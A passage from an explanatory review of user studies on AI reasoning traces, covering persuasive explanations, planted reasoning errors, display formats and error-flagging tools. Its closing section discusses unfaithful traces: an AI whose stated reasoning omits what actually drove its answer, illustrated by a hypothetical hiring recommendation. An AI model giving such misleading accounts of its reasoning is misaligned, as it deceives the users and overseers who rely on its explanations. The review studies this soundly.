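Participants also seem to have used the quality of the trace to decide whether to accept an answer. They accepted only 36 per cent of the answers when they rated a raw trace unhelpful and 87 per cent when they rated it helpful, but they were right more often in the first case (67 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent). A confused trace may therefore be a useful warning, which a designer would remove by tidying up the text.

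### Explanations written to persuade

If one-sided reasoning increases reliance because it persuades, more persuasive text should increase reliance further. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a certain level. All of them saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

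People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The researchers had predicted that reliance would rise with persuasiveness, but it tapered off with the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because their exaggerated language put readers off. They had also predicted that accuracy would fall, but it did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.44).

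A later, unplanned analysis suggests that the extra reliance did not improve accuracy because much of it came from cases in which the AI was wrong. The model was right about 70 per cent of the time, or in roughly 14 cases out of 20. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, accuracy would therefore have improved if agreement with right and wrong predictions had risen by the same number of percentage points. For accuracy to stay the same, participants had to follow one additional wrong prediction for each additional right one. Following one more of the 14 right predictions raises agreement with them by 7 percentage points, while following one more of the six wrong predictions raises agreement with those by 17.

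This analysis needs to be replicated in a preregistered study, and the main test could have missed small changes in accuracy. Still, the pattern is similar to that in the hiring experiment, and it appeared even though Marusich and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right. This feedback apparently did not teach them to discount the explanations.

### Missing steps and confident wording

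In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes that a careful reader could find in a model's reasoning and counted how often people noticed them. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a description of a social situation, the model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail.

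| Reasoning | Reported an error (per cent) | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions, which fits the earlier finding that inconsistencies alert readers to unreliable answers. But most overlooked missing steps, which are harder to spot because readers have to reconstruct the argument to see that something is absent. Some readers may also have noticed the gap but thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

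Participants trusted flawed reasoning less than sound reasoning, and their trust ratings were below the middle of the scale even when the reasoning was sound. The researchers' warning of "blind trust" applies mainly to people who missed the errors. Among participants who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their trust in the system at 1.99 on average, while those who reported none rated it at 3.12, nearly as high as the rating for sound reasoning.

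Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning behind it. They interpret this to mean that people judge reasoning by its conclusion, though they acknowledge that it does not show that agreement reduces attention. Someone who spots a bad step may reject the verdict because of it, and someone who dislikes the verdict may call the reasoning wrong without finding a particular mistake. All participants had to say whether there was an error, so ordinary readers, who aren't asked, would probably notice fewer errors.

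The researchers also varied the wording, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" and "obvious" in others. Participants reported errors in 50.4 per cent of cases with hedged wording, 47.0 per cent with neutral wording and 40.5 per cent with confident wording, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages must include cases where the reasoning was sound, because the average for flawed reasoning was about 58 per cent. So part of the drop could be due to fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for missing steps, so confident wording probably made people overlook real errors.

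Missing steps were also the most common flaw in real output. The researchers found them in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of the reasoning they examined from six models that process both pictures and text. Any argument leaves some steps out, so the figure depends on which steps the researchers considered necessary. Automatic checks could help, but they involve a trade-off between catching missing steps and avoiding false alarms. A model told to look specifically for missing steps found 90 per cent of them but also flagged half of the sound reasoning.

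### When people do find the errors

A reasoning display can sometimes help people find mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) presented the same problems to 50 people in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller subproblems. The problems involved arithmetic, logic and factual questions, and the reasoning averaged about four steps. The researchers planted one error in some of the texts and asked participants to identify the faulty step.

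| Format | Found the planted error (per cent) | Reported an error in correct reasoning (per cent) | Chose it as their favourite (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 60.0 | 12.5 | 6 |
| Plain steps | 95.5 | 7.7 | 22 |
| Plan, then execution | 57.1 | 19.2 | 26 |
| Subproblems | 90.5 | 20.8 | 22 |

Plain steps did best on both measures of accuracy. Greater suspicion does not explain this, since it would have increased false alarms. Participants slightly preferred reasoning that began with a plan, although they caught far fewer of its errors.

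The samples were small, since 21 correct answers out of 22 would give 95.5 per cent. Lim and colleagues also note that the answer-first format is poorly suited to planted errors because it contains little reasoning to plant them in. The comparison between 95.5 and 60.0 per cent is therefore weak evidence that showing steps is better than showing none. The comparison with the planned format is fairer and suggests that adding structure can make errors harder to find.

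Lim and colleagues' participants were asked to find an error in a visible step, which they could check against a short problem in front of them. This is close to the condition that Vasconcelos and colleagues identified, that checking must take little effort and must expose the mistake. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, participants could check every claim about past candidates and find nothing wrong, because the mistake came from information the AI lacked. To catch it, they had to ask whether the argument was relevant to a candidate with this personality score.

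Dividing reasoning into steps does not guarantee that people will find errors, even in arithmetic. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write self-contained steps with labelled premises and results. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it used. The 37 people who saw this display rated it significantly more useful and easier to use than 43 others rated ordinary reasoning. But they correctly judged whether answers were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the others, which was not a significant difference. Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would have given 50 per cent. The new responses were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have offset the format's benefits.

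Software can also direct readers to suspicious steps in a long trace. ReasonDiag, presented in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), checks factual claims against web sources and tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It marks errors in red and draws arcs to the later steps they affect. In a test on 13 traces, it found 80 per cent of the errors, but only about 31 per cent of the steps it flagged were wrong. Chen and colleagues accept these false alarms because a reader can check a short list of flagged steps faster than a hundred steps. Sixteen users rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but such ratings are weak evidence of better judgment, since Schröppel's readers also liked a display that did not help them.

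One ReasonDiag user found that the model had recalled a baseball statistic and marked it as uncertain, then repeated it as fact in later steps without new evidence. A summary of those later steps would have given readers the number without the uncertainty.

### Reasoning that persuades and reasoning that misreports

The text in the hiring experiment may well have described the AI's reasons accurately, since the AI had information only on education and experience, and the text discussed only these. The text led people to wrong decisions because they found a good argument based on incomplete information too persuasive.

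A trace can also misreport what produced the answer. Suppose a candidate's file includes a remark that the director dislikes her. The AI recommends against hiring her because of this remark, but its trace mentions only her lack of experience. Even if the argument is sound and the decision is right, the trace is unfaithful because it omits what drove the answer. A researcher can test for this by deleting the remark and rerunning the system several times. If the recommendation consistently changes, the remark affected it, and the trace was misleading because it left the remark out.

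Anthropic's researchers drew attention to this problem in their 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In a May 2026 paper, Palod and colleagues still say that language models offer no guarantee that their explanations are faithful. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries instead of the full traces. A summary could leave out the director's remark even if the full trace mentioned it.

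Faithfulness is also different from logical validity. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on grade-school mathematics using only valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of their correct answers still came with invalid traces. Models trained on partly scrambled traces were almost as accurate, although none of their traces passed verification. The paper did not test whether traces are faithful, and a model may do useful work internally even when its trace is invalid. A mistake in the trace therefore does not prove that the answer is wrong, just as some of the vehicle Recommender's mistakes did not affect its choice.

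Displays that use arguments on both sides, plainer steps or hedged wording may make people less easily persuaded, but they do not make a trace more faithful. ReasonDiag checks the claims in the text, so it could confirm every statement about the candidate's experience and still miss the director's remark. Making a trace faithful would not solve the problem of persuasion either, because the hiring participants would still have had to remember the information the AI did not have.

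Readers do not seem able to judge faithfulness from the text. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5 per cent of the raw traces and 83.0 per cent of the one-sided arguments, even though DeepSeek V3, a different model from the one that gave the answers, had written those arguments afterwards. A manager who suspects that the director's remark influenced a recommendation would learn more by removing the remark from the file and asking several times in new conversations than by rereading the trace.
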